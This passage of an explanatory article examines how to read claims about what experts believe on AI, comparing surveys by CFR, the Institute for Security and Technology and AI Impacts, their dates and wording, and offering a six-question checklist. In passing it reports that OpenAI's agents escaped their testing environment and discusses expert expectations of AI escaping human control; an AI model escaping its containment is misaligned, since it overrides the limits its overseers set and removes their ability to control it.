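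Bouchard had originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard argued that this left no suitable option for someone who expected AI to stagnate, and that calling so much progress "slow" might raise everyone's expectations. Murphy answered that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

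Events have fit Murphy's view better on this point, at least outside robotics. In the slow scenario, AI rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, but by the end of 2026 it was producing hundreds of them in mathematics. Bouchard was still right about the question's design, because a survey should offer an option for every view that a fair number of people hold, including views that turn out to be wrong.

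### Experts in what?

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 experts about AI and the world in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 80% expected AI rules to be fragmented, and only 5% expected national institutions to keep pace with the technology. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

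The 350 respondents were experts in foreign policy, though someone who reads only the headline could easily think they were AI researchers. They are the right people to ask about treaties, and their pessimism is relevant to claim 5, since a coordinated slowdown would need governments to agree. But they were also asked whether only a few actors would still be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and they split 46% to 54%. Brandt and Segal think this depends on whether AI keeps improving mainly through more data and computing power, which is a technical question that expertise in foreign policy doesn't help answer.

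The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* describes a survey of 111 national security practitioners. Nearly half had worked in the US defence department, and almost a quarter had spent 20 years or more in government. The institute reports "urgent concerns" about catastrophic risks. Forty percent of respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or higher, and a third expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years.

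The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least ten million people. By most estimates of excess deaths, COVID killed more than that. An engineered virus or a war could reach the threshold and leave more than 99% of humanity alive, so the 40% isn't evidence about extinction. The 40% isn't especially high either. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to a far worse outcome, although their question had no deadline and they had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything.

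Other claims about what experts think are not based on a survey. On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, announced a statement criticising Anthropic for its work on recursive self-improvement. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) opens with "Experts agree", then asserts that this work will rapidly create systems we cannot control. Further down, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, attributes a similar belief to "most experts". Neither sentence cites any evidence of what experts think. The statement's signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Rutger Bregman, who are well known but do not study AI for a living.

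The available surveys support a much weaker claim. In 2023, about half of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control AI would lead to extinction or something similar. Someone who sees a 10% chance of losing control does not believe that we will lose it. The interviews by Field and colleagues come closer to supporting the stronger claim, because most of the researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as a severe and urgent risk, but calling something a severe risk is different from predicting it. "Many experts fear" would have been accurate and nearly as effective.

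### How old is the answer?

The date on a report is usually its publication date, and the answers in it can be much older. The table shows when people answered, or when the evidence ends, for some of the main sources.

| Source | Answers or evidence from | Published | Approximate age in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | 2024 (preprint), October 2025 (journal) | 3 years |
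| London survey | Mid-2024 | 2026 | 2½ years |
| LEAP, first three rounds | June to autumn 2025 | November 2025 | 1 year or more |
| Bengio and colleagues | Before December 2025 | February 2026 | 1 year or more |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | By early September 2026 | 5 to 7 months |

A two-year delay matters much more for a survey about AI than for a survey of geologists. It can mean comparing people who had just started using ChatGPT with people who have watched AI help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The surveys of national security practitioners and of AI authors are therefore hard to compare even where the questions are similar, because one group had seen almost three more years of progress.

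Each new article that cites an old result makes it look current. In September 2026, Axios reassured readers that, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, "today's systems" couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Those were the systems of late 2025, which could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The conclusion may well have still been true in September, but the report couldn't have shown that because its evidence ended months before OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment.

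### Six questions about what "experts think"

A reader can catch most of these problems by asking six things about any claim that experts believe something:

1. Who answered, and what are they experts in?
2. When did they answer, as opposed to when did the results come out?
3. Who asked them, and who paid for it?
4. What were the exact words of the question?
5. How many people declined or didn't reply?
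6. Which of the five claims does the answer support?

The answer to the third question is a reason to check a result more closely, but rarely a reason to dismiss it. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which has a clear position on AI risk, supported the survey of national security practitioners. But the survey's organisers published their definition of a catastrophe, so anyone can see what the 40% means. The fifth question matters because of non-response bias. A reader who can't find how many people were invited should treat the percentages as describing only the respondents.

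The Axios story "Here's how AI could kill us all" is a good test because it opens with a claim about researchers. It reported that they had just shaken the world by publicly admitting to a "non-zero chance" that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years.

That sentence was based on posts by a few researchers at Anthropic, one of whom had just resigned. They had written the posts that week, so the evidence was recent. But nobody had asked for their views. Jacob Coxon chose to post, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks chose to back him, each in his own words. "Non-zero" is Axios' own summary, and even a chance of one in a billion would be non-zero. Thousands of their colleagues posted nothing, and we can infer little about their views from that.

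The posts show that those researchers accept claim 1, that extinction is possible, but they support claim 2 only as Hubinger's view. The acknowledgement wasn't new, since hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023. It would have been more accurate to open by saying that three current and former Anthropic researchers think AI could kill everyone, that one of them puts the chance above 10% within a decade, and that a 2023 survey suggests most AI researchers wouldn't rule it out.
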